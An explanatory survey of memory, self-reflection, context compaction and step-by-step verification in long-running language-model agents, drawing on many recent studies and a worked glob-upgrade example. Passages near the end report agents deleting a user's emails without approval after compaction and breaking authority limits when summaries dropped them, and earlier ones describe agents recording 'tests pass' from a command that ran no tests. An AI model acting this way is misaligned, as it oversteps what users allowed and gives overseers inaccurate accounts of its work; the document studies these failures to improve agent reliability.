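# Memory and self-reflection in long-running language-model agents, and their limits in checking many-step work

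## What is agent memory, and what does it mean to verify many steps?

A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop. The program gives the model a task, and the model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the model chooses again. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, search for information and do parts of scientific research, and a single task may take hundreds of steps. A language model on its own retains nothing between calls, so the program keeps information from earlier steps and earlier tasks for the model to use later. This information is called agent memory.

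Memory lets an agent work for longer, but it also makes the work harder to check. A conclusion near the end of a long task usually depends on results from much earlier. To trust the conclusion, someone has to know which of those results the agent tested and whether they still hold after what the agent has done since.

### The agent loop

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the loop as a short formula. At step $t$ the agent picks an action

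$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation (what the agent has just seen, such as the output of a command), $m_t$ is whatever the agent has fetched from memory, and $Q$ is the task. The policy $\pi$ is the language model that turns these inputs into an action. The action changes the environment, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and results.

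The model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time. The task, past actions, tool output and any memory the program inserts must all fit in this window. Text that has dropped out of the window does not affect the next action unless the program puts it back.

Software upgrades are a practical example of this. Most programs rely on libraries that other people wrote, and when a library changes, the code that calls it may have to change too. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 203 such upgrades collected from real projects. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software completed 100 of them. One upgrade moves a project from version 8.1.0 to version 10.3.3 of glob, a JavaScript library that lists files whose names match a pattern. This requires replacing calls to `glob.sync` with calls to an imported function named `globSync`.

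Suppose an agent makes the same change in a somewhat larger project, taking forty steps. It raises the version number, installs the new library and corrects the calls in a module that builds archives. At step 8 it runs that module's tests, and they pass. It then turns to the other modules, and at step 35 it concludes that the archive module is finished. The only support for that conclusion is the test result from step 8.

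### Fixed weights, changing text

None of the forty steps changes the model. What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In most agents the weights stay the same across steps and tasks, and changing them takes more training. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), surveying how agents use feedback, observe that training gives lasting improvements across tasks but costs more and is less flexible than changes made while the agent runs. Text is much easier to change. The program can add a line to a file between two steps, and a person can read the line and delete it if it is wrong. The same file will also work with a different model, including a commercial one whose weights the builder cannot change.

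For this reason, *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as an external store that connects the frozen knowledge in the model's weights with a changing environment. This definition is a little narrow. Hu and colleagues also count memory that training writes into the weights and memory held in the model's internal numerical states. But text and other readable records are the most common and most studied form.

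### What an agent keeps

Hu and colleagues sort memory by what it is for. Factual memory holds what the agent knows about its user and surroundings, such as the command that runs a project's tests or the user's wish to keep the public interface unchanged. Experiential memory holds what the agent has learned from past attempts about how to do tasks. Working memory is what the agent keeps available during a single task.

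Definitions of working memory vary. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, equates it with whatever fits in the context window. It seems more useful to also include the notes that an agent writes to a file during the task and can reopen, since they serve the same task and often replace text that no longer fits.

In the upgrade, the context window at step 35 holds the task, the most recent commands with their output, and the file the agent is editing. The printout from step 8 may no longer be there, but the agent's notes still contain the line "Archive module moved to globSync, tests pass. Still to do: reports, uploads." That line is also working memory, and by step 35 it may be the only record of the test run available to the model.

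When the upgrade is over, the agent can save a record of it for the next one. A collection of such records from past tasks is an experience store. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two main forms of record raw and condensed experience. Raw experience is the detailed trace of an attempt, which the agent can consult or imitate directly. The paper takes these traces from successful attempts only. Condensed experience is a rule, plan or warning that a model has distilled from traces of both successes and failures. After the glob upgrade, the raw record would be all forty steps, while the condensed record might be one sentence: "When you move past version 8 of glob, look for the old call in the test files as well as in the source." Some systems keep both forms, but ReasoningBank (2025) gives its agent only condensed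 experience. Other stores hold executable code, such as a script that rewrites every old glob call.

A raw trace preserves the evidence, including what each command printed, but it is long and takes up space in the context window that the current task could use. A condensed lesson is short and may apply to other libraries, but it omits the evidence. An agent that reads only the sentence about test files cannot tell whether it came from one upgrade or twenty, or whether anyone ever confirmed it.

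### Writing, managing and reading

Records do not simply pile up. Du describes memory as a cycle in which the agent writes records, manages them and reads them back, and puts the writing and managing into one update rule:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

The store after a step, $M_{t+1}$, depends on the previous store, the latest input $x_t$, the action, the feedback from the environment (here $o_t$) and any reward signal $r_t$. In a well-designed system, the operation $U$ adds new entries and also summarises, removes duplicates, ranks entries by importance, settles contradictions and deletes entries. Part of this management is consolidation, which means rewriting many records into fewer, more general ones. For example, after upgrading five libraries, an agent might replace five separate lessons with a single rule about searching test files for old calls.

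Some agents read from memory once, at the start of a task, and others read repeatedly as they work. The program usually looks for records that resemble the current input, but these may not be the useful ones. In Du's example, a user asks why something crashed, and the useful record is the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

Systems also differ in how they select what to store and fetch. Some follow fixed rules, such as summarising the history after a set number of turns. Others let the model choose by calling memory tools, as it would any other tool. Models can also learn to manage their own memory, but this requires considerable training.

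Whichever method a builder picks, the agent's decisions determine what goes into the store, and the store then shapes later decisions. Du warns that a single bad record can contaminate the store for many steps. If the agent had written "all tests pass" at step 8 after running the tests of only one module, every later step that read the note would start from false information about the project.

Reflection belongs mainly to the writing side of this cycle. The model reviews an attempt and writes down what went wrong or what to do next. The memory survey by Luo and colleagues treats reflection as a function that takes a completed trajectory and some criteria for judging it, and returns a new memory entry containing a critique or a correction. In Reflexion, a system from 2023, for example, the model writes a critique of itself after an attempt and stores it for the next try. An agent can also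 reflect in the middle of a task. The model criticises its own draft, the program adds the criticism to the context window, and the model revises, without needing to store anything for later tasks.

Luo and colleagues see it as an advantage that a stored reflection is separate from the trajectory behind it, because this keeps the useful reasoning and leaves out the noise. But it also makes the reflection harder to check, because a later reader gets the model's verdict without the evidence it was based on.

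### Feedback from outside and the model's own judgment

The value of a reflection depends a good deal on where its verdict came from. External feedback is a signal of success or failure from a source outside the model, such as a test, a proof checker, a simulator, or the environment. Intrinsic self-correction is revision that uses only the model's own judgment. The agent relied on external feedback at step 8, when it ran the tests. If it had only reread its changes and found them correct, it would have been relying on its own judgment.

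Liu and colleagues point out that a bare pass or fail does not explain a failure. In the simplest systems, the program discards a failed answer and asks the model for another without telling it anything about the first. A critique by the model can offer an explanation, but the model then has to find its own mistake.

External feedback can also mislead when the testing software works correctly. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied outdated versions of the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents. An obsolete reference in one such file led agents to a test command that ran no tests but appeared to succeed. If the agent in the upgrade had used a command like that at step 8, it would still have written "tests pass" in its note. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) studied agents that had to update a project's tests to match changed code. The agents ran the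 tests and fixed those that failed, so they could not deal with outdated tests that still passed.

### Three checks on a chain of steps

Multi-step verification means checking each step in a chain along with the earlier results it relies on. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical solutions step by step, gives an example in its annotation rules. A solution adds 5 to the result of its first step and gets 8. The addition is correct, but annotators must mark this second step wrong because the first step was wrong.

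*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$ as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify $s_i$, but would not be if any member were removed. A step has a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, and an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise. To find both, Mukherjee and colleagues had a language model identify the premises of every step, checked each step for native errors, and then followed the links between steps to find accumulation errors. Checking each step against its premises alone, rather than against the whole preceding text, raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

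They used mathematical word problems, where a true premise stays true. An agent's premises are often observations of something the agent itself keeps changing, so they can become false. Verifying a conclusion in a long task therefore means asking whether it follows from its inputs, whether anyone checked those inputs, and whether they still hold.

The conclusion at step 35, that the archive module is finished, follows from the module's passing tests only if those tests cover the behaviour that the new library might have changed. Luo, He and colleagues note that existing tests can miss faults that an upgrade introduces, so passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Even a plain contradiction can go unnoticed at this point. *SymStep* (2026), a paper on checking logical reasoning, describes a solution to a small puzzle that correctly identifies Adam as the engineer but lists him as the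 teacher in its final answer. Each new sentence continued the solution without being checked against what had already been established.

Whether anyone checked the input depends on what happened at step 8. The agent wrote in its note that the tests passed, but not which command it ran, how many tests that command executed, or whether it ran the command at all or only expected it to succeed. The agent could find out by rereading the trajectory, if the program has kept it.

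The remaining question is whether the input still holds. Suppose that at step 21, while repairing the reports module, the agent edited a helper function that the archive module also uses. The agent did run the test at step 8, and the result was correct, but the code has since changed. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with memory in groups of agents, makes the same distinction: a later observation can rule out an earlier statement for current use, although the statement may remain historically correct. *TRACE* relates this idea to truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979 and which revise a belief when its justification changes.

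Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, explain that an ordinary prose note is a poor basis for this last check because it records where an agent checked a claim but not what the agent checked it against. They propose rating every stored claim separately for the strength of its evidence (unknown, partial or proven) and for its freshness, meaning whether the claim's source has changed since the check. On these scales, the result from step 8 is proven but stale. A remark such as "probably still fine" would blur the two ratings and hide the reason for doubt. Results can go stale for reasons other than edits to the project's own code. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) also lists changes to libraries, the compiler and the runtime (the software that executes the program), and adds that a change may leave old evidence valid, invalid or uncertain.

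At step 35, the agent should run the tests again, which takes one command. This becomes impractical at a larger scale. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) considers stores that hold thousands of claims about a project whose code changes constantly. Rechecking every claim would take thousands of test runs after each change, and most of them would be wasted. Anand examined 10,369 claims, each a test that passed before a code change, and found that 184 (1.8 percent) failed afterwards, even though he had deliberately looked for changes likely to overturn old expectations.

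Discarding every claim whose file has changed is wasteful too. In the artificial projects that Hsu and colleagues built, that rule marked about 88 of 96 program behaviours as suspect when a change had affected only about 17. A better note at step 8 would have recorded the test command, the number of tests that ran, the installed version of glob and the exact state of the code the tests exercised, including the helper function. With that note, the agent could have seen at step 35 that the helper had changed at step 21, and rerun only the archive tests.

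## Why do agents go wrong in long chains of dependent steps?

The glob upgrade took forty steps, and many of them relied on something the agent had done earlier. Suppose each step had a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance of getting all forty right would be 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, so an agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail a third of its long tasks. This calculation is simplified, because in practice agents repair some of their errors, while other errors lead to more.

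### The arithmetic of long chains

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ this gives about 0.61 for 50 steps and 0.37 for 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length $H$ at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

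$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 can work for about 69 steps before its success rate falls to one half, and a model with an accuracy of 0.999 can work for about 693. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two, even though the second can work ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error fails the task. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and use them only for illustration.

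*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared the formula with 10,664 attempts by nine models at artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. The $p^n$ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant within a run, and in long runs it fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. So the curve can have roughly the right shape even when that assumption is false.

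In Mittal's hardest task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, and no model completed more than a third of the sixteen-link chains. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, all old by late 2026, so this is not a current limit. Mittal also calls collapse on long enough chains a mathematical certainty, but that is true only if agents don't correct their errors.

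### Errors that cluster, heal or spread

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, observe that a confused agent tends to stay confused, which makes errors at different steps positively correlated. This can make the simple formula too pessimistic. For example, if an agent never errs on half of its tasks and is right 98 percent of the time at each step of the other half, its average accuracy per step is 99 percent. It completes 57 percent of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37 percent the formula gives, because all its errors fall in the same half of the tasks.

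Clustering has the opposite effect on retries. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) reports that agents solved 81.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real software projects, within three tries. If attempts were independent, they should have solved 98.6 percent. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts staying in the context window, which raises the error rate of the next attempt by a factor of 7.1 in the fitted model. However, differences in difficulty could produce the same gap, because an agent will fail all three tries at a problem it can't solve, even without the failed attempts in its context.

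Agents also repair many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at web and desktop tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one attempt, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and soon reopened the airline's page. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78.

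Agents are much more likely to finish a long task if they can repair their errors. If an agent gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs half of its errors, one step in 200 leaves an error unrepaired, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 percent. A checker that catches errors would help in the same way.

A single uncorrected error may still cause a task to fail. Duan and colleagues report that agents completed 60 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18 percent when they recovered from some, and 21 percent when they recovered from none. It is unclear how much recovery itself contributed to the difference, because easy tasks make both recovery and completion more likely.

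The damage an error does depends on what the agent builds on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a database table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis that uses the table then gives inflated results. Each query runs normally and nothing on the screen looks wrong, whereas the flight agent could see that its text had gone to the wrong place. Other errors are obvious but permanent, as when an agent deletes a backup before the data has finished transferring.

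### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to find out why accuracy falls during a run. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

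They scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell, likely because the context grew longer or because it contained earlier mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

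A model becomes more likely to make new errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from how language models are trained. Models learn largely by predicting the likely continuation of a text, and after a page of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Reasoning models are trained to write out their working before they answer. Qwen3 models in this mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, makes it less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the earlier working no longer appears in the history, so the model works out each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

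Two other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this task suits that remedy because the latest total contains everything the model needs. A coding agent that dropped its early steps would lose the test result from step 8. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

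The same paper measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The models that failed by turn 15 were answering without reasoning, and their results were already well short of the best performance in 2025.

The effect of self-conditioning on agents is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts that other researchers had annotated, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent may repeat a failed action because it cannot find a better one, and reading the record cannot rule this out.

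*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested why agents repeat failed tool calls. When a call fails, the surrounding program normally adds the call and its error message to the context. In six small models choosing among four candidate actions, this raised the probability of choosing the failed call again from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Copying the text of the call accounted for 83 percent of the effect.

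An instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt, as Yang recommends, made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the failure. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76 percent of the effect. These models had at most 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models in most working agents, and the copying weakened as model size increased.

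Larger models may even benefit from seeing an earlier error if they also see its correction. Duan and colleagues found that once an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type in that attempt, compared with 48 percent of errors of other types. Part of this gap probably arises because some types of error are easier to fix, and the types an agent has already fixed are likely to be among them.

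### HORIZON: sorting failures by cause

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how agents fail as tasks get longer. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks. For the web and operating-system tests, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved.

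The study covers 3,132 trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. (One figure labels the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without explanation.) Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. In the robot simulation, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 93 percent of attempts at the shortest tasks, then 41, 26 and 7 percent as length increased. The Claude agent's success rate fell from 96 percent to 4 percent.

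To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues drew up seven categories, based on earlier studies and on failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. Four concern the course of the attempt:

- **Environment:** something changes or goes wrong outside the agent, or the agent fails to notice a change.
- **Instruction:** the task is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
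- **History error accumulation:** an early mistake persists and distorts later work.

The other three concern the agent's design:

- **Memory limitation:** the agent cannot keep or retrieve all the information it needs.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stops applying an earlier instruction or fact.
- **False assumption:** the agent treats a guess as true without checking it.

A language model then read the failed trajectories and assigned the labels. To test the labels, two experts independently classified 40 failures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with one of the experts was 0.84. The model can therefore reproduce one expert's judgments quite well, but the other expert disagreed with some of those judgments, and 40 cases is a small sample for seven categories.

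| Domain | Success rate | Main labels among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 24.1% | Planning 74.9%, environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 40.3% | Planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Database | 36.9% | Planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |
| Robot simulation | 42.2% | Planning 94.9% |

Planning errors were the largest group in every domain, making up 64.9 percent of the GPT failures and 46.5 percent of the Claude failures. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3 percent of the GPT failures and 2.2 percent of the Claude failures. Claude's failures more often involved the environment (32.5 percent) or the instructions (16.5 percent). The overall share of the three design categories is uncertain because the main text gives 27.5 percent, but the paper's separate figures for the two models imply about 15 percent.

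History error accumulation made up only 0.1 percent of operating-system failures and did not appear elsewhere. This is surprising if early errors do as much harm as the other studies suggest, but the labelling may hide their effects. The paper labels its example trajectories by the nearest cause, so a bad plan at step 30 could count as a planning error even if it followed from a mistake at step 5.

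Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow longer. They also class memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and history error accumulation as mainly long-task problems. Their results show that longer tasks fail more often and that planning errors are common overall. But they publish no breakdown of failure types by task length, so their claim about which types become more common in longer tasks still needs evidence.

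### Newer models last longer

Agents have improved quickly since the models in HORIZON came out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if the model completes it half of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post about AI forecasts, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours. The post warns against taking the number literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even its enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail.

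*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of METR's data, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Time horizons are not counts of steps, so $p$ cannot be calculated from them. Part of the improvement may come from models recovering from errors more often. Duan and colleagues compared three models and found that, on tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64 percent.

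### Missing, overlooked or unused information

Two of HORIZON's examples show how hard it is to tell why an agent failed to use something it had seen. In both, the agent must find the total of a cancelled order on a shopping site. In the first, it reads the figure, $365.42, opens the video games page and then goes back to the order history to look for the total again. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of working memory. In the second, the agent states the same figure, says it will report it after visiting the video games page, and keeps leaving the order page until it reaches the 60-step limit. They list this failure under history error accumulation.

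The second agent had the figure when it wrote it down. The figure may have dropped out of the first agent's context, or it may still have been there without the model finding it. The agent's behaviour alone often does not show which of these happened. A developer can check the exact text that the program sent to the model and, if the figure was there, ask the model for it directly. A correct answer suggests that the model can find the figure but did not act on it.

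Agents can go wrong because they are missing information. Text disappears when the program cuts old messages or replaces them with a summary, a process known as compaction. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never broke a limit on their authority when the summary kept it, but broke it in 87 percent of cases when the summary left it out.

Mittal found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when the program shortened the context, and concluded that the number of steps does more harm than the amount of text. But shortening the context also removed some of the model's earlier work, so missing information could explain part of the result. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks with frequent compaction, which suggests that short contexts can work well if they keep the important information.

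A model can also miss something that is still in its context. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered overall scores by 24.3 percent on average. The drop was 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Scores fell most on finding specific information and answering questions about documents. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 on retrieval but stayed near 98 on learning from examples in the prompt.

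Some of the average decline is due to missing information, because the test cut out the middle of any text too long for a model's context window. But models also overlook information in much shorter texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 used evidence least when it was in the middle of the context, in tests of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Longer input does little harm when the extra text contains nothing the model needs. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test that padded a set of puzzles with irrelevant ones, increasing the input from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 42.0 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

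**Agents sometimes fail to use information they already have.** One example is the agent that stated the order total and then disregarded it. Gumaan's experiments give a more exact example. When a small model's program failed, the error message made the model less likely to write the same code again. But the failed code was also in the context, and the model's tendency to copy it had a much stronger effect.

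Instructions can also lose their effect over a long conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models become less likely to obey rules that forbid something, but keep obeying rules that require something. A required phrase keeps appearing in the model's own replies, which may remind it of the rule, while obeying a ban produces no such reminder. The paper describes this as only part of the explanation and attributes more of the effect to the growing amount of text that competes with the rule. On that account, the model may overlook the rule rather than read and disregard it.

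A memory module helps most with missing information. It can store the order total outside the context and put it back when the agent needs it. It can also help with overlooked information by moving a relevant fact from the middle of a long history to the latest message. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second agent for both, which tracks requirements, earlier attempts and unfinished goals, and decides when to remind the main agent of them.

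Giving the model another copy of information it has already found may have no effect. Removing text can sometimes help more, as when Gumaan replaced a failed call with a description of the failure. For planning errors, the most common failures in HORIZON, a better record of the task will help only when the agent planned badly because it had lost or overlooked something.

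## Do notes and managed context keep a single long task on track?

Notes can keep information available to an agent after the original text is gone, but writing a note uses up an action, and every note the program puts back into the context gives the model more to read. Results so far conflict. In one large study, a scratchpad helped none of ten models on long tasks, while in another, a second agent that issued reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate by 8.3 percentage points. Differences in what the agents could already see without the notes explain much of the conflict.

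### The main designs

The simplest design is a scratchpad. The program gives the agent a tool for writing down anything it finds worth keeping, and shows these notes to the model again at later steps. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an agent finds an overdue total in a spreadsheet and notes it before opening the report where the figure belongs. A new note can replace an outdated one.

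Compaction replaces old messages with a summary, so it does not rely on the agent to notice what matters as it works. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the usual procedure. When the space left in the context window falls below a threshold, the program adds an instruction to summarise the history. The model writes the summary, and the program builds a new context from it and the last few steps, keeping each action with its result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both compress their context with model-written summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

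The model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the problem in one line, where $C(H)$ is the summary of a history $H$:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Suppose the test command ran forty tests in one version of the glob upgrade, and in another it ran none but appeared to succeed. If the summary in both cases is "archive tests pass", the model cannot use it to distinguish them.

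Some programs therefore keep the full history outside the context and let the agent retrieve parts of it. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), the agent searches a log of its own run with programming tools. A program can also drop the running conversation and write a new prompt for each decision, with a fixed amount of space for the current state, the rules and selected memories. Or it can leave memory management to a second model, which follows the work, keeps notes and decides when to show one to the agent.

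### What summaries leave out

*Slipstream* (2026) reports that compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, is the dominant approach in recent agent software. Losing information this way therefore affects many agents. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) starts from runs in which an agent succeeded, compacts the history partway through, and lets the agent finish from there. Accuracy averaged 56.7 percent across models, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5 percent. The summary may not have caused every failure, because an agent that has succeeded once can fail on a second try.

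Yet the frontier models in *You don't need long context* lost little or no accuracy under frequent compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests this may be because many benchmark tasks have a fixed goal, no user who adds instructions along the way, and files that show what the agent has done so far. The study also examined 44 coding sessions with real users, using a model to extract 269 constraints that people had given before a compaction. The summaries kept about 81 percent of these constraints. They lost 6.2 percent of feature requirements, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of statements about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from half-finished code what it was building, but not that the user wanted the public interface left unchanged.

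Losing an instruction of this kind can cause damage. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 percent of sessions when it received only a message such as "continue".

Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent cannot tell a plan the model wrote from a fact it observed. If the summary of the glob upgrade includes "reports module uses globSync", the agent may have made that change or only intended to. The paper proposes comparing each entry in a new summary with the history and deleting those the history does not support.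 This is a good time to check because the program still has the history.

*RECAP* (2026) changes the training instead. It gives a summary a higher reward when the agent behaves more as it would with the full history. This reward alone would also preserve mistaken behaviour, but *RECAP* rewards the agent for completing the task too.

### A scratchpad that helped none of ten models

Khanal and colleagues tested a scratchpad on 396 tasks of four lengths, measured by how long a person would need. Each length had 33 tasks each in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) attempted every task three times with the scratchpad and three times without it. Of 23,760 planned attempts, 23,392 ran to completion.

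The study gives partial credit, since an agent may do most of a long task and still fail it. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and the score for an attempt is

$$\text{GDS} = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{subtask } i \text{ completed correctly}].$$

GDS stands for graceful degradation score. In one task, the agent must repair a program that queries its database too often. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. The average scores without the scratchpad were:

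| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. Human working time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 actions, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of similar length.

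The scratchpad was very basic. The agent could save notes with an extra tool, `add_to_memory`, and the program inserted them into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) at every step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, no model scored higher with the scratchpad. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Scores fell by 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2, 0.08 for Qwen3 30B and 0.06 for Mistral Nemo.

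Khanal and colleagues count six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but they treat a loss of 0.03 as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B and as neutral for DeepSeek V3. A safer reading is that four models clearly did worse and six changed little.

The researchers attribute the losses to overhead. Each attempt was limited to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens, and note-taking used up part of both. This is plausible, and two Llama models had gained slightly from the scratchpad on shorter tasks, where the list of notes was short. Repeating the long tasks with higher limits would test the explanation.

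The result does not extend easily to other kinds of working memory. Both versions of the agent received the conversation history at every step, so many of the notes probably repeated text the model already had. Notes could help much more when an agent works for several hundred steps and its program has to drop or summarise old text. The study also included no proprietary models and ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

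In the paper's data, a notepad alone did not make the agents more reliable. The abstract's claim that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" performance on long tasks is too strong, even for the ten models tested.

### A separate agent for reminders

*Remember When It Matters*, a paper from Meta, uses the term "behavioural state decay" to mean that information stops influencing an agent's decisions, whether or not it is still in the context.

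The proposed remedy is a memory agent, a second model that runs alongside the one doing the work. In the main experiments it runs at every step. It receives the task, the last eight messages and a memory bank, and first updates the bank by saving or deleting entries. The bank has three parts:

- **Status:** progress, open problems and risks, which only the memory agent sees.
- **Knowledge:** requirements, file paths and other facts that should stay true during the task.
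- **Procedures:** what the working agent has tried and what happened.

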